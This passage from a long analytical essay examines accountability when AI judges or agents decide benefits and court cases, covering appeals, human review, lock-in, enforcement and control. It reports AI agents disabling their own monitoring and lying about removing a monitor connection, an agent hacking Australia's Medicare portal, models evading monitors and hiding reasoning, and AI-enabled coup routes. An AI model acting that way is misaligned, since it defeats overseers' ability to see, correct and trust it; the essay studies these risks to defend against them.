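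Phillips could still have asked a higher court to correct the ruling. Appeals can work well against AI's most obvious errors. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. In the same article, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, explains why such errors are worse from a judge than from a lawyer: "When judges do it, it becomes the law."

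An appeal is less useful against a machine's findings of fact. Appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge about which witnesses were telling the truth, because the trial judge watched them testify. If software had assessed the witnesses from a transcript, there would be no reason to defer, but the appeal court would have to know that software had done this.

A case file often would not show whether a judge had used AI. In February 2026, a US appeals court noted that a trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in a case on Texas election law. The appeals court was hearing such a case from that judge, but called it "uncertain" whether it was the same one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court had learned more about the use of AI from the judge's interview than from the case file.

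Two other federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants found invented quotations and other errors. One blamed an assistant's use of AI and the other an intern's. According to heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*, both said their staff had skipped several checks that drafts normally went through, but neither explained why. The judges also removed the faulty decisions from the record. Mississippi's attorney general objected and attached a copy of one to her own filing, which kept it on the public docket, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

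Accountability for these judges therefore came mostly from the opposing parties. The office that administers the federal courts doesn't systematically track such incidents, according to a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Its interim guidance warns judges against delegating decisions to AI, but the warning has little force if nobody counts the breaches. Ruth would find it harder than a state attorney general to notice an invented precedent, and harder still to preserve a copy.

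### How often reviewers disagree

Many governments promise that a human will review what the software recommends, but in some cases the reviewers almost never disagree with it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Staff had little time for each person, and some worried that their superiors would question a change.

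Results were better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could compare the score with both.

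Experiments don't show a universal tendency to defer to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Dyevre's review found that criminal judges have often given automated advice little weight. How much a reviewer defers probably depends on the job, including the time allowed and the information provided.

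If reviewers rarely disagree with the system, they might be careless, or the system might be excellent. We need to know the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, *d*, and the share of right ones that they overturn, *w*. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, review reduces the total number of errors only when *ed* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half of its mistakes. Review helps as long as reviewers overturn fewer than about 2.6% of the correct recommendations. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. The more accurate the system is, the more easily reviewers can do harm by overturning its recommendations, unless they have evidence that the system lacks. An office could measure the share of mistakes its reviewers catch by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to their work,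 as airports test screeners with fake weapons in luggage. It would correct those recommendations before they affected anyone.

### What makes an appeal real

Even excellent reviewers can correct only the decisions that reach them. Suppose a faulty rule produces 1,000 wrong decisions, 100 people appeal and 70 of them win. The other 930 decisions stand. If the first successful appeal obliged the office to find everyone affected by the rule, the office could correct all 1,000. Robodebt lacked this link between the individual case and the rule. Abiri includes it in a credible "second look", which needs impartial reviewers with access to the system, published timelines, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

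Ruth's appeal would also have to start with a letter she could use, stating that the office had counted £19,000 as hers and had assumed from an outward flight that she had moved abroad. Her payments would continue until someone had heard her side, since a claimant who can't pay rent may accept a wrong decision just to reach a settlement. The reviewer would need the power to look outside the record, such as by asking the ferry company for its passenger list. The reviewer would also need enough time, and no reason to fear a supervisor's questions about disagreeing with the decision.

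An office that used AI to save money would have to spend part of the savings on people who sometimes overrule the AI, and those people would look unproductive in any year when it worked well.

### Agents that change the record

All these checks depend on an intact record of what the system did. The subpostmasters' cases went wrong partly because the Post Office resisted disclosing Horizon's error log, but the log existed and eventually helped to clear them. A modern office might give Ruth's claim to an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as email and databases. The agent might request her bank data, update her file, write to her and keep the log of these actions. Recent incidents suggest that such a log might not always survive.

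In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents disabled monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In one, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other, an agent that was moving a program removed the connection to a monitoring system so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not removed the connection. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards.

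OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents were doing software-engineering tasks inside the company, and nothing in the account shows that they planned to escape responsibility. Even without such a plan, an agent in a benefits office that was told to tidy up old files could interpret the instruction too broadly and delete the only evidence that someone had changed Ruth's address.

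In an earlier incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a system outside the company, the Medicare Statistics Portal of Australia's public health insurance system, and obtained both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister said that, as far as the government knew at that stage, the agent had not accessed personal information (quoted in SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). The government heard about the breach only in September. The prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays by officials in Canberra as well.

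For those months, the Australian public couldn't demand an explanation because it didn't know there was anything to explain. Automated monitoring hasn't reliably filled such gaps. The Next Web reported that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had found cases of agents breaking out of their intended limits only through manual audits and outside researchers. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which it could do because it had kept the records.

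### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers often monitor an agent by having another AI model read its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

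Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These tests measured what the models could do when instructed, not how often they would do it unprompted. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

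This affects investigating past mistakes as well as preventing new ones. UK AISI's earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides oversight into audits before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs and investigation after an incident. If the agent that handled Ruth's claim left no readable reasoning, an investigator might see that it opened her messages and then stopped her benefit, but not whether the joke to her sister was the reason.

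### How all three parts can fail together

In Robodebt, the parts of accountability failed at different times. The government avoided justifying averaging for years, but it kept its documents, which later helped to restore the other parts. An inquiry could read the documents, question the officials who had written them, and give the victims' lawyers grounds for more compensation.

If an agent can alter its own log, all three could depend on a single source. If the log is incomplete, Parliament doesn't see the error. If the office relies on the agent to explain what happened, its justification repeats the agent's account. And if nobody can establish the cause, the office, the supplier and the officer who signed the decision can plausibly blame one another. Rost argued that a system far beyond human understanding would weaken several checks at once, but an agent that could edit its own log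 might do the same without being unusually intelligent.

The remedies have to make the parts independent of one another again.

| Part of accountability | What an agent could do to it | A possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen | Delete a log entry or switch off an alert | Send a copy of every entry at once to a separate body whose files the agent can't change |
| Having to justify | Give a false or incomplete account of what it did | Compare the account with records that others hold, such as the bank's or the ferry company's |
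| Facing consequences | Leave too little evidence to show who was at fault | Make the office liable by law, whatever the cause |

The separate log is the most important of these but the least complete. It would record that the agent had opened a file but not why, and it would be useless if the agent could act through a channel nobody had thought to log. It would also be another sensitive record about Ruth that someone would have to protect.

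Making the office liable would compensate Ruth even if the evidence were lost, though it wouldn't by itself uncover the mistake. A legislature could go further and treat any gap in the log as evidence in the claimant's favour. Robodebt and Horizon did the opposite and made people pay when they couldn't fill the gaps in someone else's records. If gaps counted against it, the office would sometimes lose cases it should have won, but it would have a strong reason to keep the log out of the agent's reach.

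## Would such a judge fix today's values in place?

A court can be accurate, explain its decisions and correct its mistakes, and still enforce values that most people have given up. An AI judge could do this to a whole society in two ways. Its builders could design it to resist change, or it could enforce the law so completely that people never got the chance to show that a law was wrong. The first would take deliberate effort and AI that could run a state without human help. The second is the more immediate danger, because it could happen by accident, even under a system that Parliament could change at any time.

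### What value lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines global value lock-in as a change from a time when powerful actors might end up with any of many different values to a time when they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. The paper considers periods of millions of years, but the same before-and-after comparison works for a country's courts over a century.

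The philosopher Toby Ord had used the term in *The Precipice* (2020) for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Applying this definition requires knowing who is able to change what, which can be hard to say. Suppose the AIs that administer a benefits system have the power to raise the savings limit but never will, because they were built to dislike raising it. It is unclear whether Ord's definition covers this case, whereas the definition used by Finnveden and colleagues depends only on how likely the limit is to change.

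They admit that their definition has a weakness too. It puts a ruler who makes a first guess permanent in the same category as a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to change its mind because it has already heard most of the arguments.

### How an institution could keep its values

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that an institution already dominates the world's armies and economy. It then examines how such an institution could pursue the same values indefinitely.

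The institution would first have to store its values in detail. Founders have long tried to bind their successors in writing, but a text can't answer questions, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented long after they died. An AI could answer questions on the founders' behalf. They could spend years discussing borderline cases with it and leave it enough data about themselves to predict how they would have ruled on cases they never considered. A comprehensive record of their lives would be ideal for this.

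Keeping the data intact is the easy part. Finnveden estimates that an institution would have about a 99.99% chance of preserving a million gigabytes for a billion years if it stored five copies of every bit and reset each copy daily to the majority value. Someone would also have to keep replacing the hardware.

Even if its data stays intact, an AI could still change its behaviour, because it has to learn about the world to do its job, and learning might alter what it cares about. For a hard case, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original judge and tell it only what it needed to know. Since a summary can slant a case, the institution could start several copies, give each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. A majority vote would remove differences that were effectively random. If the copies still couldn't agree, the institution could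 pick a safe compromise and keep the troublesome argument away from its systems in future or, in the extreme, halt philosophy altogether.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its opponents. Regimes often fall when soldiers or officials stop obeying, but AI staff that shared the institution's aims would have no reason to stop. They could also watch everyone else. According to the paper, even assigning one AI to watch each person would eventually take only a small share of the economy's output, and far less surveillance would probably be enough.

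### A court that never changes its mind

Without the army, this is a design for a court. Suppose Britain had built one in 1950 around the values of the judges and ministers of the day, and in 1990 a man charged with having sex with another man argued that the law was cruel and protected nobody. Human judges would know that people had been making this argument for decades and that many of their colleagues had come to accept it, but a fresh copy of the 1950 judge would be hearing it for the first time. If that copy rejected the argument, the next defendant would have to make it to another copy that had never heard it.

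If the argument persuaded the judge, the institution might treat this as a malfunction. One of the paper's tests for unwanted change is to summarise the better-informed judge's view for a less-informed copy of the judge. The judge fails if the copy is confident that the judge has abandoned a rule the copy never wanted broken. Most moral progress would fail this test, since people were usually confident of the opposite view beforehand. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would suppress changes caused by reflection as well as those caused by corruption, and they hope that many institutions would want to keep the changes caused by reflection.

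An ordinary national court could not fix today's values in place by itself, because a parliament could overrule it or switch it off. The values would stay fixed only if whoever controlled the court also wanted them to.

### What a majority vote can correct

Majority voting works very well against random mistakes. Suppose five copies of a judge vote on every case, and each independently gets 1% of cases wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies err. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance that exactly three err is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 9.8 in a million. The chance that four or five err adds almost nothing, so the majority would decide about one case in 100,000 wrongly, compared with one in 100 for a single copy.

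Now suppose the copies all make the same mistake in the same 1% of cases, such as counting money that belongs to a dead parent's estate as the claimant's savings. They would all vote against Ruth, and the court would still be wrong in 1% of cases however many copies it used.

| Copies voting | Wrong decisions per 100,000 cases if errors are independent | Wrong decisions per 100,000 cases if all copies share the error |
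|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | About 30 | 1,000 |
| 5 | About 1 | 1,000 |

By design, every copy would share the founders' prejudices, so the other copies would outvote any single copy that began to depart from them. This doesn't refute the paper, which recommends voting only against random drift.

The attempt to keep values fixed could also fail if all of a society's AIs shared a flaw in their reasoning. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) posted a summary of their work on an online forum, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined an AI finding an argument that seemed convincing only because it exploited such a flaw. All the AIs would accept it and start pursuing something the founders never intended, while believing they were being faithful to the founders' values. Finnveden broadly agreed that this was a problem for any society that kept thinking about its values. Such a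 society could repeat its reasoning under many conditions to look for flaws. It could also forbid its AIs to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, which Finnveden thought was a bad idea. People under such a system might end up with values that neither they nor the founders had chosen.

### How ordinary software could slow the law down

Courts could fall behind the times even without this technology. In *Cyborg Justice* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof describes a milder process she calls technological–legal lock-in. A court's outlook normally changes without anyone planning it, because human judges have new experiences and eventually retire or die. Software stays the same until someone pays to change it. Officials get used to it, companies lobby to keep it, and a previous government's policy may remain in the code after a new one takes office. The public is also less likely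 to notice a rule in software than in a statute. Crootof says this would add to the existing conservative tendency of the common law, which judges develop case by case.

Giving an official the power to override the software would not necessarily solve the problem, because overrides are meant for rare exceptions. If it became normal for people to spend months abroad caring for elderly parents, an official might have to override a rigid residence rule every day instead of once a year. Many officials would stop overriding it, or come to see the software's answer as the natural one.

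Crootof was writing about systems that learn patterns from past decisions, but newer systems may be easier to redirect. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, a single instruction largely determined whether a language model prioritized following the rule or reaching a just result in the case. An office could change such an instruction quickly. The obstacle would then be institutional, since someone with the authority to change it would have to notice that people's values had changed.

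### How breaking the law can change it

People often notice that values have changed when others break the law and nothing terrible happens. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, an essay first published in The Guardian and posted on Schneier on Security in July 2026, Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier argue that AI surveillance threatens this process. They expect these systems to detect every offence, even littering and jaywalking, add it to the person's government record and issue a fine immediately.

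Penney and Schneier trace the acceptance of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana through three stages. At first most people considered them immoral and the law forbade them. Then opinion changed while the law stayed the same, and finally the law changed too. They argue that these changes required a counterculture, whose members tried forbidden ways of living and eventually convinced others they were acceptable. Few people will try such things if they know that a machine will see and punish every attempt.

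The argument is older than today's AI. Moxie Marlinspike, who later founded the messaging app Signal, made it in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), soon after voters in two American states had legalised marijuana. Schneier on Security's *The Value of Breaking the Law* quotes his point that Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, although its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal there until 2001. If the police had caught every offender until then, voters would have known few same-sex couples. Schneier on Security's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) adds that nobody can tell in advance which of today's illegal acts will later seem like progress, so a state can't exempt the right ones.

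An AI could also stop people before they break a law. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes a government that sends everyone personal instructions throughout the day about how to comply with the law, then uses any disobedience as evidence. A person who ignored an instruction could not later claim she hadn't known the rule. Penney's research has found that personal legal threats from an authority can make people less willing to speak and act freely.

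### The repeal of sodomy laws

The history of sodomy laws in the United States is a well-documented example of the three stages. Before 1961, all fifty states had a sodomy law. Many people broke these laws, and the police rarely enforced them against consenting adults in private.

In 1955 the American Law Institute, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, recommended that states stop treating private, consensual sodomy as a crime. It argued that punishing something many people did weakened respect for the law, that the conduct harmed nobody else, and that arbitrary enforcement invited blackmail. The Supreme Court repeated these reasons in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003, text at FindLaw). Illinois followed the recommendation in 1961, and other states did so later. In 1986, 24 states and the District of Columbia still had sodomy laws, and by 2003 only 13 states did.

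In the Texas case, police entered John Lawrence's apartment after a report of a disturbance with a weapon, and found him having sex with Tyron Garner. Both men were fined $200. The Supreme Court struck down the Texas law, and noted that even the states that kept such laws generally didn't enforce them against consenting adults in private. In *What Did Lawrence Hold?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats this lack of enforcement as central to the decision, which he reads as a version of desuetude, the old doctrine that a law can lose its force through long disuse. On this reading, if the authorities hardly ever enforce a criminal law that touches on important interests, that suggests the public no longer shares the moral view behind it.

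### What full enforcement would remove

An AI judge with a comprehensive record would have weakened most of these reasons for repeal. Sodomy was hard to prove because it happened in private. In the nineteenth century, a court couldn't even convict a man on the word of a consenting partner, who counted as an accomplice. Messages and location data would have provided the missing evidence. Facing near-certain punishment, fewer people would have broken the law, so reformers could not have said that it penalised something common. Courts could not have cited a pattern of nonenforcement. The complaint about arbitrary enforcement would also have disappeared, because the judge would have enforced the bad law equally against everyone.

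The conduct would still have been harmless, but fewer people would have had reason to believe that. Voters who disapprove of something in the abstract may change their minds when they learn that a brother or colleague has done it for years. Under full enforcement, they would have learned of it from his criminal record. The offenders in Re's story about the Watcher made poor campaigners for the same reason.

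Disobedience was only part of the history, however. The American Law Institute's recommendation came from lawyers, and in Britain an official committee recommended a similar reform in 1957, which Parliament enacted ten years later. Lax enforcement may also have kept some of the laws on the books, since people seldom campaign against a law that nobody applies. Lawrence and Garner could bring their challenge only because Texas, unusually, had prosecuted them. A state that prosecuted everyone might have provoked a revolt much earlier, but this seems less likely when the offenders are a small and unpopular minority.

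Widespread lawbreaking doesn't always lead to a better law, either. Dorf on Law's *Property Outlaws* (2010) gives the example of speeding in America, where police usually let drivers exceed the limit by five or ten miles an hour. Legislators don't raise the limit to match, partly because drivers would then exceed the new one. When a gang war leads to a wave of killings, officials change how they enforce the law against murder, and nobody suggests repealing it. Breaking a law helps to change it mainly when the violation itself reveals a problem or a possible solution. *Order with Outlaws?* (2007), a comment on work by the legal scholars Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal, says that repeated violations of property law can reveal that a system distributes property badly and demonstrate one way of fixing it.

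Full enforcement would threaten people who only want to live differently in private and whose example persuades others later. It would not stop protesters who break a law openly and accept the punishment, since they want the authorities to notice.

In administration, a full record could partly replace what officials learn by tolerating small breaches. Suppose an office has quietly let people like Ruth go over the savings limit for a few days while they arrange a funeral. After some years, its staff could tell Parliament that the rule needs an exception. An AI that enforced the limit every time could count these cases precisely and report them, perhaps sooner than the staff would have. But someone would have to ask for the count, and meanwhile each family would lose money. Counting also wouldn't help where fear of detection had already stopped the behaviour, because the record would contain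 almost no cases.

### Is AI already narrowing opinion?

Even without punishing anyone, AI could reduce the variety of views from which new values emerge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes this worry, drawing on earlier work on "knowledge collapse". Language models tend to give similar answers, and people increasingly rely on them instead of libraries and other sources, so they may encounter fewer points of view. The paper adds that similar answers aren't bad in themselves, since a model that gives fewer false or abusive answers also gives a smaller range of answers overall.

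In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to work out when an AI could fix a false belief in place, and looked for signs of this in real conversations. Their mathematical model has one AI and *n* people, all estimating the same quantity, such as the share of benefit claimants who cheat. Each person gathers some evidence and tells the AI their estimate. The AI combines these estimates and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, and the cycle starts again.

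Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives to each person's view and *b* the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of people, the repeated opinions outweigh the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the product is 4 if both weights are 0.2, but only 0.25 if both are 0.05. Trust doesn't have to be very high for the group to go wrong, although people probably give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The model leaves out fact-checking and other ways for an AI to learn the truth independently of its users.

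Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents, playing members of the public, repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four controversial topics. Their views converged on one extreme or the other. This is weak evidence about people, because the same small model played all the agents and the authority.

The real data came from a website that gave people free use of OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers study their conversations. It covered about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. On this main measure, variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers could study three occasions when the site switched to a newer version of a model,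 and the trend turned downward each time. Among the most active 1% of users, whom they followed individually, variety fell after updates on all six of their measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

*Doom Researching* (2026) calls these findings partial support for the hypothesis, which seems fair. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and that other causes are possible. The study also measured what people typed, not what they believed, and someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics may hold the same opinions as before. A randomised trial that followed people's views over several years would be much better evidence.

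### The case for some stability

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be possible with sufficiently advanced AI, not that it is likely, and they think it may be that almost nobody would want an institution they couldn't later change. In the forum discussion, Dai objected that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than what it would sacrifice, since a method that kept values fixed by destroying most of what people care about would hardly be worth using. But a state could also reach lock-in gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers might first secure a few decades of stability and then extend it, without anyone ever deciding to fix their values for good. A government that bought an AI court to make its decisions more consistent might take the first step toward lock-in without thinking of it that way.

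Some stability is also good. Most people would be glad if no future government could bring back slavery, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that societies may need some permanent protections, if only to keep worse values from becoming permanent. Crootof compares a society that binds itself to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. She recognises that the comparison is limited, because Odysseus bound only himself. A legislature that writes today's values into a court's software also binds people who haven't been born. This is easier to justify for a right that protects those people from the state than for a savings limit.

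Human courts can also preserve old values. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law, and it did not overrule that decision until *Lawrence*, 17 years later. An AI judge might have corrected the error sooner, but the court's way of correcting it would be hard to reproduce with identical copies. By 2003, six of the nine justices had changed, and the new majority adopted the reasoning of Justice Stevens's 1986 dissent, which it said should have decided the earlier case. Five copies of one judge would probably not have produced that dissent, and if one copy had, the vote would have discarded it as noise.

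### A judge that follows later votes

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few it had agreed to accept, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It notes that an AI-run state could prevent revolutions while still letting people change it by voting. For precise rules, such a judge would be better than what we have now. If Parliament raised the savings limit to £20,000 on Monday, every decision could use the new limit on Tuesday, without anyone having to retrain thousands of officials.

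The judge would have a harder time keeping up with changes in broad standards, such as whether a punishment is "cruel" or a claimant acted "reasonably". Parliament rarely votes on what such words mean, and human judges have usually adjusted the meanings as opinion changed. Crootof notes that Volokh would replace AI judges every three years for this reason. A court could also publish every case in which its copies disagreed, as human courts publish dissents, so that legislators and later judges could see where the law was unsettled.

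A judge that follows votes could still fix today's values in place if people's opinions stopped changing. New opinions often begin with a few people doing something that the majority dislikes. If the judge catches all of them, the public may never have a reason to reconsider, even if the judge follows its votes faithfully. If the judge also advises the public, as chatbots now do, those votes may partly reflect the judge's own opinions.

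A state that wanted its values to stay open to change would therefore have to limit what the judge could search, as well as make sure it obeyed new laws. Penney and Schneier would confine automated enforcement to areas where it is less likely to frighten people out of speaking and acting freely, such as routine administration. That might include checking a bank balance against a savings limit, but it would exclude reading Ruth's messages to her sister, even if only to find out where she lived.

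## Who should control the system, the record and the rules?

A limit on what an AI judge may search is useful only if someone can enforce it. Enforcement requires control over the system (who can run it, retrain it or switch it off), the record (who can search it) and the rules (who decides what counts as a breach). In Ruth's case, this control is divided. Parliament sets the savings limit, banks and other offices hold most of the data, and the department runs the software. That division is worth keeping because anyone with sole control could misuse it, and whoever held the full record would be unusually hard to remove.

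### How the record protects its holder

A body that can search everyone's messages can also search those of the people who supervise it. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in office in 1972, and kept files on the private lives of politicians. In 1964 the bureau anonymously sent Martin Luther King a tape of his sexual encounters, with a letter that King understood as urging him to kill himself. Richard Nixon wanted Hoover to leave, but worried in a recorded conversation that Hoover might bring others down with him, including Nixon. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term.

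Hoover's agents had to pick a target and then collect material on them. A comprehensive record would already contain such material on every judge, legislator and auditor, and the office holding the record might never need to threaten anyone. A member of parliament who knows that the office can read her messages may decide not to ask an awkward question about it. The office could also work out from an auditor's train tickets which branch he will inspect next, and clean up that branch before he arrives.

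A good rule would let the office search a supervisor's data only with permission from a court, which would normally tell the supervisor afterwards. Leaving supervisors out of the record would also solve the problem, but it would exempt the powerful from searches that everyone else undergoes. The court's own judges would need the same protection, so a different court would have to approve searches of their data.

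### Six candidates

| Controller | Who could remove it | Who could misuse the record | If it refused to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government executive | Parliament or the voters | Ministers, against their opponents | Courts could rule against it, but would need officials to obey them |
| Courts and parliament | Voters replace legislators, but senior judges are very hard to dismiss | Court staff, or the majority party | The executive could withhold money and staff |
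| AI company | Its directors or controlling shareholders, while the state could end the contract | Executives, engineers, or a government that put pressure on them | The state could sue or seize the computers, if it could manage without the company |
| International body | Member governments acting together | Its staff, or a member state's spies | Members could leave and stop sending data, but it might keep its copies |
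| Several rival systems | The state could drop any one supplier | Any supplier with a copy | The others could carry on |
| The AI itself | Whoever still controlled its computers, if anyone did | The AI | Perhaps nobody could make it |

The executive is the obvious choice, since it already runs the benefits office and voters can vote it out. Between elections, the House of Commons can remove a British government, but the government usually leads the House because it normally commands a majority there.

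Courts and parliament are better placed to set limits on the system than to run it. Both Houses have to vote to dismiss a senior judge, which has happened once, in 1830. This protects judges from ministers, but it would equally protect a judge who misused a database. A court that ran the system would also have to hear complaints about its own software.

An international body might suit cases that cross borders, such as Ruth's if Britain and Spain disagreed about where she lived. But international organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so she might be unable to sue it. Voters would also have little influence over such a body, the weakness Rost found in the European Commission.

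Using several competing systems would avoid dependence on a single one. But someone would still have to choose between them when they disagreed, and if each supplier needed its own copy of the record, every added supplier would be another place it could leak from.

An AI that answers to nobody is attractive because it has no party to help. But people would have to hope that it accepted correction even though it could resist. Rost considers three ways this might happen. The AI might value being corrected, but making sure of that is the alignment problem (getting an AI to want what its makers intend). Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system far more capable than people. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the AI would work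 out that governing well requires people's trust. That would be good, but people could confirm it only after giving up control.

Keeping a human in charge doesn't remove the danger. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on the orders of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He thinks the amount of power such a system confers matters more than who operates it.

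### Could control of an AI become control of a country?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed argument that a few people could use AI to take over a state. Its premise is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey limits even dictators, and it describes three ways someone could exploit this.

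A leader could openly make the AI workforce loyal to himself. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Each generation of systems would build that loyalty into the next, until the army was using systems that had it. Or a small group could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself. These routes are possible whether a country has one leading AI company or several, and none requires the AI to disobey anyone. In the first, the danger is that the AI does exactly what the leader says.

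An automated court would be worth capturing even without an army. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully against opponents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a head of state monitors the population, takes selected opponents to court, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He then uses emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. If he had a comprehensive record, every charge could be genuine, and each case would look proper by itself.

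A plot is more likely to be refused or exposed when it needs more people. If each of *n* officials independently has a chance *p* of refusing an order or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 3%, that chance is more than 99% with 200 officials and about 14% with five. Real officials are not fully independent, because they watch what their colleagues do and fear the same superior, but a plot that needs 200 people is still much riskier for the plotters than one that needs five.

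Two hundred copies of one AI model would probably all carry out the order or all refuse it. This also suggests an objection to the paper. If the model's developers had trained it to refuse such orders reliably, the leader couldn't find a more willing clerk, because every copy would refuse. An AI civil service could therefore be a stronger barrier than a human one, as long as the leader couldn't retrain or replace it.

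Another objection is that the paper assumes AI that outperforms top human experts and, for some routes, robots that replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues accept that this was far beyond the AI of 2025. The objection is weaker for selective prosecution, which needs much less advanced technology. Software that searches bank records and drafts a charge already exists, and the main barriers to this misuse are the law and the separation of the databases.

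The paper warns that a war or another crisis could rush the tests that armies would presumably run before trusting AI systems with weapons, and that outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing. There is little evidence so far that AI systems can have undetectable loyalties. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but the paper describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. A leader who used AI to seize power might also lose that power to the AI if its apparent loyalty was false.

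The proposed remedies have drawbacks. Davidson and colleagues would share powerful AI widely enough that no small group has it alone, but some of the same abilities would help terrorists. They would avoid merging AI development into one national project, although they concede that a single project might have better security and less reason to race. They also admit that a determined leader could remove many safeguards. They reply that some protections, such as the terms of a contract, can't be changed without the other side's agreement, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would never start unless they saw an easy opening. This is a reasonable argument for the safeguards, but it gives little idea of how much they would reduce the risk.

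### Who controls the AI companies

A state that bought its judging system from an AI company would depend partly on how that company governs itself. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between its founders and a trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the terms in the company's October filing. A single special share gives the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however much stock the company sells to the public. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the public's. The founders lose the share once their holding company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

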